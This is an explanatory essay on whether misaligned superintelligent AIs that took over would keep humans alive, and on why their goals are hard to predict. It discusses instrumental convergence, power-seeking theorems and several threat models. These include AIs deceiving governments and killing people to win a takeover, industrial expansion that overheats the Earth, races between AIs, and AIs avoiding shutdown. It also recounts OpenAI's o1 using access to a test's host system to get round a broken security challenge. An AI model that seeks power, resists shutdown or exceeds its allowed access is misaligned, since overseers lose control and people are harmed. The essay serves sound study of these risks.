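# Whether a superintelligent AI would keep any humans alive, and why its goals are hard to predict

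## What exactly is being asked?

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI often discuss a takeover, in which AI systems far more capable than people seize control of the world. A narrower question is what would then happen to the people. Some researchers expect every human to die. Others think that an AI able to reach the resources of whole galaxies would need only a tiny fraction of them to spare humanity, so even a weak reason to do so might be enough.

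The question is whether anyone would survive if AIs that do not share human goals had already taken over. Ryan Greenblatt put it in this form in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, where he asked what fraction of people would die if misaligned AIs took over. How likely a takeover is is a separate question, since someone can think one very unlikely and still believe it would kill everybody, or expect one and expect to live through it. Statements for the general public often combine the two questions. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. Nate Soares, the institute's president, said much the same when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him whether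 superhuman AI would kill everyone. Both statements start from the building of the AI, so they include a view on whether humans would lose control of it as well as a view on what it would do to them afterwards.

### The basic terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including planning and science. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from scratch in three days and became better than any human, without studying human games. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, but a superintelligence would have that kind of advantage in engineering, persuasion, military strategy and anything else that takes thought.

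Writers who say that a superintelligent AI "wants" things or has goals need not mean that it feels anything. MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean only that an AI keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense. It drops any plan that stops working, but nothing its opponent does makes it ease off out of mercy.

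A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps with another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives filling in a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone wants to do it for its own sake, but people do it because the trouble from not doing it would get in the way of things they care about.

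A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from what its makers intended in ways that matter. Suppose engineers want a robot to win at chess, but the goal they give it is to raise the number in a memory register that counts its wins. The robot can then raise the number without playing chess. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) described this case in *AGI-08 Talk*. Greenblatt uses the word only for AIs that go egregiously against their developers' intentions and that no other group of humans controls, so a small mismatch of this sort would not be enough. A dictator who conquers the world with an obedient AI therefore falls outside the question. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) treats that danger separately, since an AI can be aligned in the narrow technical sense of trying to do just what its user wants, while the user wants something terrible.

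In an *AI takeover*, misaligned AIs take effectively all power from humans by means other than deals they keep. For example, AIs would have taken over if they gained control of the world's armies, power grids and factories by deceit, but not if they bought them from people and kept paying the agreed price. Greenblatt also excludes from this definition futures in which digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

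One claim central to the debate is the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Either could be intelligent, because by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which is as useful for pursuing a silly goal as a noble one.

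Bostrom argues that a very clever being could spend its time counting sand, even if doing so is pointless. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and planning well is what makes an agent powerful. The thesis has some minor exceptions, since a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long. It is also only about what is possible, so it can't be used to predict which goals a real AI would have. Bostrom adds that it may be hard in practice to give an AI the goal one wants it to have.

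*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Omohundro's chess robot is again an example, this time with a goal that really is about chess. If someone switches it off, it plays no more games, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to acquire more energy, matter, space and time, which would help it play more or better. Omohundro wrote that unless its designers took great care, it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". An AI that counted sand would have the same reasons. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a future version that no longer had that goal would count less sand. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom disliked the word, which suggests an urge like hunger, because the argument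 only needs an agent that can work out what would help. The formal case for the thesis is still disputed, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who defend it, call it credible but not yet established.

Together, the two claims explain why human survival is in doubt. An AI could have a final goal that doesn't involve people and still have a use for the land, energy and materials they need to live.

### How the question arose

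Omohundro had set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008). He argued against the assumption that an AI with a harmless goal will be harmless. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote a widely quoted sentence saying that the AI has no feelings about you either way, but you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". Bostrom's 2012 paper gave the two theses their best-known form and credited Omohundro's work as pioneering.

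None of this dwelt on whether a few people might be left alive. That argument began in earnest with Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post meant to show that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy it. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment that the post had missed the crux. Sparing people would take so little, he wrote, that even a tiny preference about them, for or against, would outweigh whatever the AI could gain from their resources, so the debate should be about whether the AI would have such a preference. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2024 with an essay arguing that superintelligences would not leave the Earth even a little sunlight. In 2025 he and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject its conclusion but consider it the closest thing to a canonical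 case for AI doom. Greenblatt's notes date from the same year. He thought them relevant to the discussion of the book, but he had begun them because someone else's estimate of the deaths seemed too low to him.

### From extinction to disempowerment

"Survival" covers a wide range of futures, and it helps to go through them from the worst upwards.

Greenblatt defines *extinction* as the death of every human in the universe within 300 years as a result of the takeover. He would not count it as extinction if people knowingly chose to end their lives or to turn themselves into something very unlike a human. He also sets aside the possibility that an AI might later simulate human-like beings who have no real connection to anyone now living.

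Short of extinction, most people could die while some survived. The AIs might kill people during a takeover, in order to win, or later, through what they went on to build. A forecast that half of humanity will die on average doesn't show how likely extinction is. It could mean that half will certainly die, with no chance of extinction, or that there is a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that no one does.

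A small population might also survive in confinement. Greenblatt describes AIs whose industrial growth boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere while they keep humans alive in shelters. An AI with only a very weak wish to preserve people might do no more than this, since keeping the Earth habitable would mean giving up more than keeping the people alive. Soares has compared the best that humanity could hope for under a rogue superintelligence to the life of zoo animals.

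Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as uploads would take even fewer resources. *Uploading* means scanning a brain and running it as software. The bodies would be gone, and a computer would run the minds or store them until someone had a reason to run them.

The mildest outcome is *disempowerment* without mass death, in which most people survive but no longer decide what happens to them or to the world. Their daily lives might be no worse than before. Greenblatt thinks it quite possible that many people would survive a takeover, but he still expects it to make the long-run future much less good. The academic literature does not always separate this outcome from the others. For example, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use "takeover catastrophe" to mean either that humans have lost control over their future or that there are no humans left.

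### What "everyone dies" can mean

Uploads are the hardest case to classify. Greenblatt doesn't count an upload as a death if the person consented or would be fine with it on reflection, but he does if they would object even on reflection. He also counts it as death if someone is changed into an extremely different person without informed consent, such as when an AI rewires everybody's brain to approve of it. In discussion, he accepted that a paused upload is also dead if nobody ever restarts it.

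Soares draws the line between survival and death differently. Responding to Greenblatt's notes, he considered an AI that stores scans of human brains and sells them to aliens, and said that most ways of doing this would involve a step most people would call death. He wondered how to classify a person whose copies are sold several times, or who first wakes in an alien zoo billions of years from now. Earlier, in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he had similarly said that an AI was moderately likely to care a little about something rather like humans, but that if it replaced humans with an improved imitation, he would still say it had killed them.

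Suppose AIs scanned every human brain with the owner's agreement, let the bodies die, and ran the minds in comfort from then on. Greenblatt would record no deaths from the scanning, while Soares could fairly say that everyone had died in the ordinary sense, though they would agree on everything that had happened. One reader of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that AIs could get people's agreement by steering them into a choice between death, a meagre biological life and a far richer one as software. Most would choose the software, and it is far from clear that this would be free consent.

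The time frame also matters. Another participant in the 2023 thread would not call it killing if an AI let everyone live out a normal lifespan but did not continue human civilisation after that. Under Greenblatt's definition, that future could count as extinction, because 300 years is ample time for the last person to die of old age.

People in the field use "doom" for almost any of these outcomes. A reader of the same thread, surprised that many participants did not expect extinction, asked whether "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for someone's estimate of the danger, meant the chance of misaligned AI, the chance that everyone dies, or the chance of bad outcomes in general. A critic of Soares argued that a warning that everyone will die should be literally true, because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.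 Soares agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" and mean that humans would be stuck in the solar system with primitive technology, an outcome he thought improbable. But he would not add a caveat for stored brains and rescue by aliens, noting that people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it.

Beyond these differences over words, there is a real disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a superintelligence would end up with strange desires in which living humans have no place. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on their book's website, they call the human wish to preserve nature a quirk that an AI is unlikely to share. Christiano and Greenblatt think it quite plausible that an AI would have *slight caring*, a preference for human survival just strong enough that it would devote about a billionth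 or a trillionth of its resources to it. They hold that either slight caring or a small outside incentive could keep many people alive. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that an *indifferent AI*, one that gives human survival no weight for or against, would kill everyone if it held all the power and nobody gave it a reason to spare people.

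## How could people die if the AI bears them no ill will?

If an indifferent AI killed people, it would be because of something else it was doing, such as building, burning fuel, guarding its position or fighting a rival. An AI might also want people dead or altered because humans feature so heavily in its training, but Greenblatt, in notes for Redwood Research, attributes only a small share of the expected deaths to this.

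### Heat, lost farmland and darkness

*Industrial expansion* is the rapid growth of an AI's factories, power plants and computers, on Earth and then in space. To begin expanding, an AI would need the ability to run mines, factories and power stations without human workers, and a goal that more energy or computing power would help it achieve. Most goals are of this kind. Its machines could then build more machines. Nearly all the energy they used would become heat, and MIRI warns that the heat and waste from such projects could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

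The physics of waste heat is simple enough to check this. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out how long a planet stays habitable if its inhabitants keep using more energy. They had alien civilisations in mind, but the same sums apply to an AI's industry. A planet's temperature settles where the heat it radiates equals the heat it receives, which gives

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1]

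Here ΔT is the warming, T₀ is the starting temperature (288 K, or 15°C), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the fraction of sunlight the planet reflects (about 0.3). The formula has a fourth root because a body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a little warming gets rid of a lot of extra heat.

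Humanity's energy use now produces about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is negligible compared with the effect of greenhouse gases. The table shows how much energy use would have to grow to reach three thresholds that Balbi and Lingam discuss.

| Warming | Likely effect | Waste heat needed (watts per square metre) | Doublings of present energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 20 | 9 |
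| 12 K | Large parts of the Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals | 42 | 10 |
| 42 K | The planet may begin to lose its water | 172 | 12 |

At the 2% annual growth of the industrial era, ten doublings take about 350 years. To complete them in four months, the AI's industry would have to double every twelve days. No human industry has grown nearly that fast, but living cells double much faster, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes partly because small things can build quickly. Slower growth would only delay the warming. With one doubling a year, the Earth would be 12 K warmer after ten years. The formula leaves out any change in the atmosphere during that time, so Balbi and Lingam think it probably underestimates the warming.

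Solar panels on the ground would produce less heat, because much of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the surface anyway. Balbi and Lingam estimate that the extra heat is at most about 30% of the power collected, but the panels need land. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots gain legal rights, outcompete people at nearly every job and become the main customers of the economy. Farming then earns less than covering the same fields with solar panels. Food runs short, pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up, and most of the remaining humans starve within a few years, although nobody intended to kill them. The robots in this scenario gain power lawfully rather than through a takeover, but an AI that had seized the land would have the same use for it.

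An AI could also leave the Earth's surface alone and still kill everyone by taking the sunlight. A *Dyson swarm* is a vast set of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares pointed out that the biosphere would freeze once an AI had enclosed the Sun. Christiano, in a comment on the post, thought that the by-products of rapid industry were a much more important and more plausible danger. Ten doublings of humanity's present energy use would overheat the Earth, while it would take about 44 to reach the Sun's whole output. This suggests that he was right about the order of events, and that industry would ruin the climate long before a swarm blocked the sunlight if much of the early growth took place on the ground.

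Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, perhaps because they dislike change. Greenblatt doesn't think this would make much difference. If several AIs shared power and only some wanted rapid growth, that growth would still happen unless the others made an agreement with them or fought to stop it.

### Living things as fuel

Wood, crops and bodies contain energy too, and an AI would have reason to harvest them as long as it got more energy out than it put in. Soares made this point in reply to people who think an AI would ignore the Earth because the Sun and the asteroids offer so much more. An indifferent AI could use the biosphere as well as the Sun.

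The amount is small, though. Soares recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, but warned that he hadn't done the calculation for years. If he is right, burning all life on Earth would release about as much energy as the planet receives from the sun in ten days. That might help an AI that was still building its first factories, but one with a finished Dyson swarm would collect as much in less than a thousandth of a second.

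Soares argued that even a brief boost in energy could be worth having early on, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, and an AI that launched its probes sooner would reach a few more of them. Christiano agreed that the energy was available but called the gain a rounding error compared with what the AI would give up by slowing its industry to protect the climate. Both can be right, because even a tiny gain is reason enough for an indifferent AI to take the energy, but not for one that cares even slightly about people.

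### The risk of a second superintelligence

Even an AI with no use for the atoms in people's bodies might kill people to stop them from building a rival. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another if left unchecked. People alone might be no match for the first AI, but a second one with different goals could be. The first AI could make everything it built robust against any future rival, or it could watch everyone all the time while clever people looked for ways around the surveillance. Soares thought killing everyone would be easier.

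Other participants in the discussion replied that a powerful AI could guard people using very few resources. One of them imagined several superintelligent police AIs for every person, running on the same kinds of computers and robots as the rest of the AI's economy. Their energy use would not be large compared with that of the person's own body, so an AI with enough resources to feed people could also watch them. Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to far below one in a billion. People would also need data centres and chip factories to build a rival AI, and an AI that had taken over would already control those.

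This is a good answer to the claim that a dominant AI would have to kill people to be safe. But it gives an indifferent AI no reason to keep them alive, since guarding them would take some effort, however little, and gain the AI nothing. It also assumes that the AI has already won. While the outcome is still in doubt, people may be a real threat to the AI.

### Deaths during the takeover

An AI might kill people to improve its chances of taking power. It would have to want power for some further purpose, and it would have to be capable of mass killing but not so far ahead of humans that it could take power without killing them.

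A weaker AI is more likely to kill many people. An AI vastly more capable than its opponents might deceive governments and disable armies so reliably that the number of deaths wouldn't affect its chances of success. A weaker one could lose, so anything that made resistance harder would improve its odds. Christiano suggested that such an AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out its threats, or that killing humans might be its only way to be sure they were harmless. Greenblatt adds, in the Redwood Research notes, that an AI that had won only part of the world might exterminate most people to protect what it held.

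Caring slightly about humans would do little to prevent this. Suppose a plan that kills a billion people is one percentage point more likely to succeed than a plan that spares them. By choosing the gentler plan, the AI gives up one hundredth of everything it hopes to gain. That is ten million times more than an AI would give up if it were willing to devote only a billionth of its resources to human survival. Greenblatt therefore expects that only a strong motive, such as having human survival as one of the AI's main aims, would greatly reduce the killing at this stage.

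Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. If there are many rogue AIs, it is more likely that at least one would benefit from a catastrophe such as a pandemic, even if it never took power itself. Greenblatt notes that safety measures could reduce these deaths even if they didn't prevent an eventual takeover.

An AI may also have a reason to avoid mass killing, because it may need human allies for a while and killing many people would make them harder to keep. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. Critch and Tsimerman describe a scenario in which human allies don't prevent the killing. Two AIs announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of humanity sides with them, and a large part of the population dies in the war between people who accept the AIs' rule and people who don't. The AIs keep the survivors comfortable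 and entertained while quietly building an economy that can run without human labour. When it is ready, they harvest the biosphere, including humans, for fuel and building materials.

### War between AIs

Humans might also die in a conflict between AIs. Such a conflict would arise only if each AI wanted more of the world than the others would let it have, and none was strong enough to impose a settlement.

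A short delay that would hardly matter to an AI without rivals could be ruinous in a race. Suppose two AIs each double their industry every ten days, and one holds back for a month to keep the Earth habitable. It will end the month one eighth the size of the other, and may well lose everything. If both waited, they would keep their relative positions and lose almost nothing, since they could still reach almost all the same galaxies a month later. Each might prefer that outcome but still press on for fear that the other would not wait. Greenblatt lists this kind of industrial race among the cases in which a small wish to keep humans alive would not be enough, provided the AIs are for some reason unable to coordinate. Very capable AIs might be good at making agreements they could check.

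Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He saw killing by weak AIs during a takeover as much the same problem, because speed and resources can be vital in a fight even when they matter little to society as a whole. He also thought AIs might kill people because they want something besides the most resources. For example, they might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or be too impatient to accept any delay. He thought it possible that an AI would not care and would kill people incidentally while gathering resources, but less likely than any of the other reasons.

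Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* to explain that last possibility. In his reply to Christiano, he said he didn't particularly expect long fights over resources, and he guessed that they disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If one AI wins quickly, it has no rivals left to race against, and people's survival depends on that AI's goals. If several AIs remain evenly matched for months or years, people could die even if none of the AIs is entirely indifferent to them.

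Rapid growth makes a quick victory more plausible because it magnifies a head start. In the example above, an AI that began a month before its rival would have eight times as much industry and might win with little fighting. But an AI might not get a month's lead. Several developers could build AIs of similar strength within days of one another, and a single developer's AI could run as many copies that develop different goals.

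### Could an AI kill literally everyone?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that human extinction needs a separate explanation from mass death, because people live all over the world in very different circumstances and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Besides showing that AI could cause terrible harm, one must explain why nobody could stop it in time and why no group anywhere would survive.

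A 2025 study from RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They examined the familiar dangers of nuclear war, disease and climate change.

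They concluded that a nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population. They judged disease a plausible extinction threat, but a germ that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Some communities would certainly isolate themselves, and an AI would have to find another way to reach them. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But the team found that deliberately warming the planet with gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could leave humans nowhere on Earth to live. Vermeer concluded overall that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but not impossible.

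The team also found that an AI would need to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt it as an objective, gain control of the relevant weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep itself running after society collapsed. Vermeer wrote that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, though he thought someone might plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to.

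These conditions describe an AI plotting in a world that humans still run. After a takeover, the AI would already meet most of them. It would control the factories and no longer need to hide. If its machines could maintain themselves, it wouldn't need people to keep the power on. It could also take its time, so a community that survived one disaster might die in a later one.

That leaves the first condition, that the AI must aim at extinction. This is reasonable for nuclear war and disease, because living far apart protects some people from bombs and infections, and somebody would have to pursue the last survivors on purpose. It doesn't hold for industrial expansion, which the team did not examine. An AI that doubled its energy use ten or twelve times would heat the whole planet, including the most isolated places, even if none of its goals concerned people.

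The study also covered only known dangers. MIRI would object that a superintelligence could invent new ones. It asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments and construction would slow them down, so 200 years of thought would not yield 200 years of technology. But no one can show whether an unknown weapon would work, and this argument gives someone who doubts that such weapons are possible little reason to change their mind.

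The case for literal extinction is strongest for industrial expansion, which requires only fast growth and an AI that doesn't mind the result. A war or a violent takeover could kill billions, but some people would probably survive unless the winner hunted them down. If the winner's factories then overheated the planet, those survivors would need cooled shelters with their own food and water, and the AI would own nearly everything needed to build them.

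## If its goals are unknown, how can its behaviour be predicted?

Nobody knows what ultimate goals a superintelligence would have, but the usual argument is that we can still predict what it would want as a means to them, including more energy, more factories and no rivals. An AI that wants these things could kill everyone without meaning any harm.

In the standard illustration, someone who plays chess against Stockfish can be sure of losing without being able to guess its next move, because the program's goal and strength are enough to predict the result. A superintelligence's goal is unknown, so a closer comparison is a brilliant player with a secret aim, such as giving checkmate with a bishop, capturing every pawn or walking the king across the board. An onlooker would still bet that the player won't give away the queen for nothing, because a queen helps with nearly any plan. The bet would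 fail if the player secretly wanted to lose.

Bostrom argued that some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This idea is called instrumental convergence. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology and resources. Later writers often treat all of these as forms of power.

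### One outcome or three

A small model shows how such a prediction can work. An AI has two paths in front of it. The first leads to outcome A and nothing else. The second leads to a place where the AI can still choose between B, C and D. An observer who knows nothing about the AI's goals has no reason to think that it prefers any particular outcome, so let the four values be independent random draws from the same distribution. The AI should take the second path whenever its favourite is B, C or D. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the favourite, so

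P(second path is best) = P(max(B, C, D) > A) = 3/4

If the second path kept n outcomes open instead of three, the probability would be n/(n + 1), or 99.9% when n is 999.

The observer can now predict what the AI will probably do without learning anything about what it wants. But the prediction relies on several assumptions, and the table shows what happens if they change. The values here are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

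| Version of the choice | Chance that the second path is best |
|---|---|
| The basic model | 75% |
| Chance, not the AI, picks between B, C and D | 50% |
| The AI values B, C and D exactly alike | 50% |
| Taking the second path costs the AI 0.25 | About 50% |
| Engineers have an 80% chance of making A the AI's favourite; otherwise the values are random | 15% |

Keeping options open therefore helps an agent only if it will get to choose between them and cares about the differences. The last two rows matter most for real AIs, because an AI can rarely gain power without giving something up, and engineers don't choose goals at random.

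### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general version of this result. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns the most reward over time. They defined the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

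POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward under the best policy, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, γ is how much a reward counts if it comes a step later, and E is the average over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent can never leave its state, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

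The main proof doesn't depend on the rewards being random. Some reward functions make the path with fewer options better. If the other path contains a copy of everything on that path, swapping the rewards between the original and the copy turns each of these functions into one that favours the path with more options. So across all the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states, the path with fewer options is never better in more than half. In the small model, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1 to the four outcomes, and 18 of them favour the second path.

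This matters for AI because designers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, whereas a running agent can end up in many other states. Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying away from the ghosts at first, even though most of these functions are very different from the game's actual scoring.

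The paper acknowledges that its theorems have limits. They cover optimal agents in finite worlds with the right symmetries, and they count every shuffle of the rewards equally, although designers try to specify good ones. In some environments, seeking power would delay an agent in pursuing most goals. The paper only conjectures that agents would go on to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and it does not settle when they would disempower anyone. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, later showed similar tendencies in many kinds of decision-maker, including ones that are not optimal, as long as changing their goals can redirect them.

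### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Bostrom's statement claims both that certain things would help an agent achieve most goals and that most agents would therefore pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

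Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes a similar point about the drawbacks of seeking power. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather have the time. An AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to improve its own mind first. Some people reply that the drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligence than for a human. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is assuming something about the AI's goals. This seems right about drawbacks such as lost leisure, but it is less convincing about delay and the risk of failure, which are bad for most goals and which greater ability would reduce.

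Gallow then assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and works out how it would behave. In a single choice between any two actions with different expected consequences, the AI is equally likely to choose either. With four actions available, it has at least a 12.5% chance of taking any given one. He finds three biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

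The even odds are consistent with the 3/4 in the small model. The AI there has four complete plans: take the first path to A, or take the second and then choose B, C or D. Any one plan is as likely to beat another as to lose to it, but three of the four plans begin with the second path.

An AI biased towards having more choices may not be biased towards staying alive. Gallow imagines an AI that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Most of its possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so an AI with random desires will probably pull it. This assumes the AI might value each course the game could take for its own sake, independently of the others. It seems more realistic that the AI would want to do something after the game, and almost any such goal would lead it to choose the safe option.

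Gallow's warning that the biases may be small is harder to answer. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Similarly, an AI could be unlikely to exterminate humanity even if it is more likely to do that than to take up gardening.

Other philosophers question the thesis at a more basic level. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts don't support the dangerous version of the thesis.

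### When power cannot rank the options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He treats an agent's power as the range of gambles it can choose, where a gamble gives each possible outcome some probability. If one position offers every gamble that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Staying alive usually offers more gambles than dying, because a living agent could do nothing and get roughly the same outcome as if it had died. If one position lets the agent improve on every gamble the other offers, whatever its goal, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Extra money, energy or computing power might have this effect, at least in an idealised case.

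Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and there may be no way to say which option gives more power. Tarsney proves this with an example, shown here for four possible outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In position Y, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

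| Agent | Chance of a good outcome in X | Chance of a good outcome in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three of the four outcomes are good | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: only one of the four outcomes is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent should choose X if it is easy to please and Y if it is hard to please, so an observer who doesn't know which it is can't predict its choice.

The problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better, whatever the agent wants, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as good. An AI with a real chance of gaining such power might therefore take large risks to get it, unless the AI already expected to do very well without it. The thesis predicts much less in a world with many competing powers, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power and seeking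 more is dangerous.

### Goals that nobody would build

Even if most possible goals would lead an AI to seek power, an actual AI's goals may not be typical. Thorstad uses an imaginary place called Dreamland to make this objection to the theorems. Suppose that, instead of entering a single shutdown state, an AI can enter a large network of harmless states that it can never leave, where all it does is count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is an easy way to make AIs safe, or a sensible agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same and not care how many there were. The second answer is more plausible, but if it is right, counting states can't show that an AI would avoid shutdown either.

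This objection doesn't apply to Tarsney's result about resources that help with every goal, because that result doesn't depend on counting states. An AI with more energy could do more of almost anything, even if it had no interest in much of what it could do.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's values shows how it might have turned out. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible person, but not one he could easily have become. There are also many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make him likely to harm her. Training might similarly steer an AI away from most of the goals counted in the theorems.

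In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training. According to Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), they argued formally that an agent that has learned some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument counts only the goals that training leaves possible, but whether those goals resemble a random sample depends on how training shapes them.

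Thorstad thinks the biggest gap in the argument for catastrophe is one of degree. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires AIs that would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control, and he thinks neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments establish this. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. This shows that a model can recognise what people would object to, but a superintelligence could recognise those objections just as well without sharing them.

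These criticisms are mainly about whether an AI would try to take over. An AI that has taken power from every government has pursued power at humanity's expense, so it can't be one of the modest AIs the critics have in mind. But it might have taken over only to protect itself, and could then leave most of the world's resources alone.

### Would an AI ever have enough?

Some goals might need only a few gigawatts, and the Earth could remain habitable if every superintelligence stopped there. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues against expecting this. His simplest argument is that AI companies would keep building more ambitious AIs. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, it would call the AI a failure and build another. Similarly, some people stop working after earning a million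 dollars, but that doesn't prevent others from building enormous fortunes. This is a good reason to expect ambitious AIs to exist eventually, though it wouldn't apply if an easygoing AI took over first and stopped anyone from replacing it.

Yudkowsky also argues that training an AI to solve hard problems rewards persistence. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve secret text. A bug in the test kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found that another mistake had given it access to the system running the test, and started a new copy of the program with a command that revealed the text. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcing chains of reasoning that led to correct answers, which taught it to notice errors and try other approaches. Similarly, Stockfish defends every pawn because its search finds the moves most likely to win.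 One could build a version that gave away pawns once a win was certain, but it wouldn't be any simpler.

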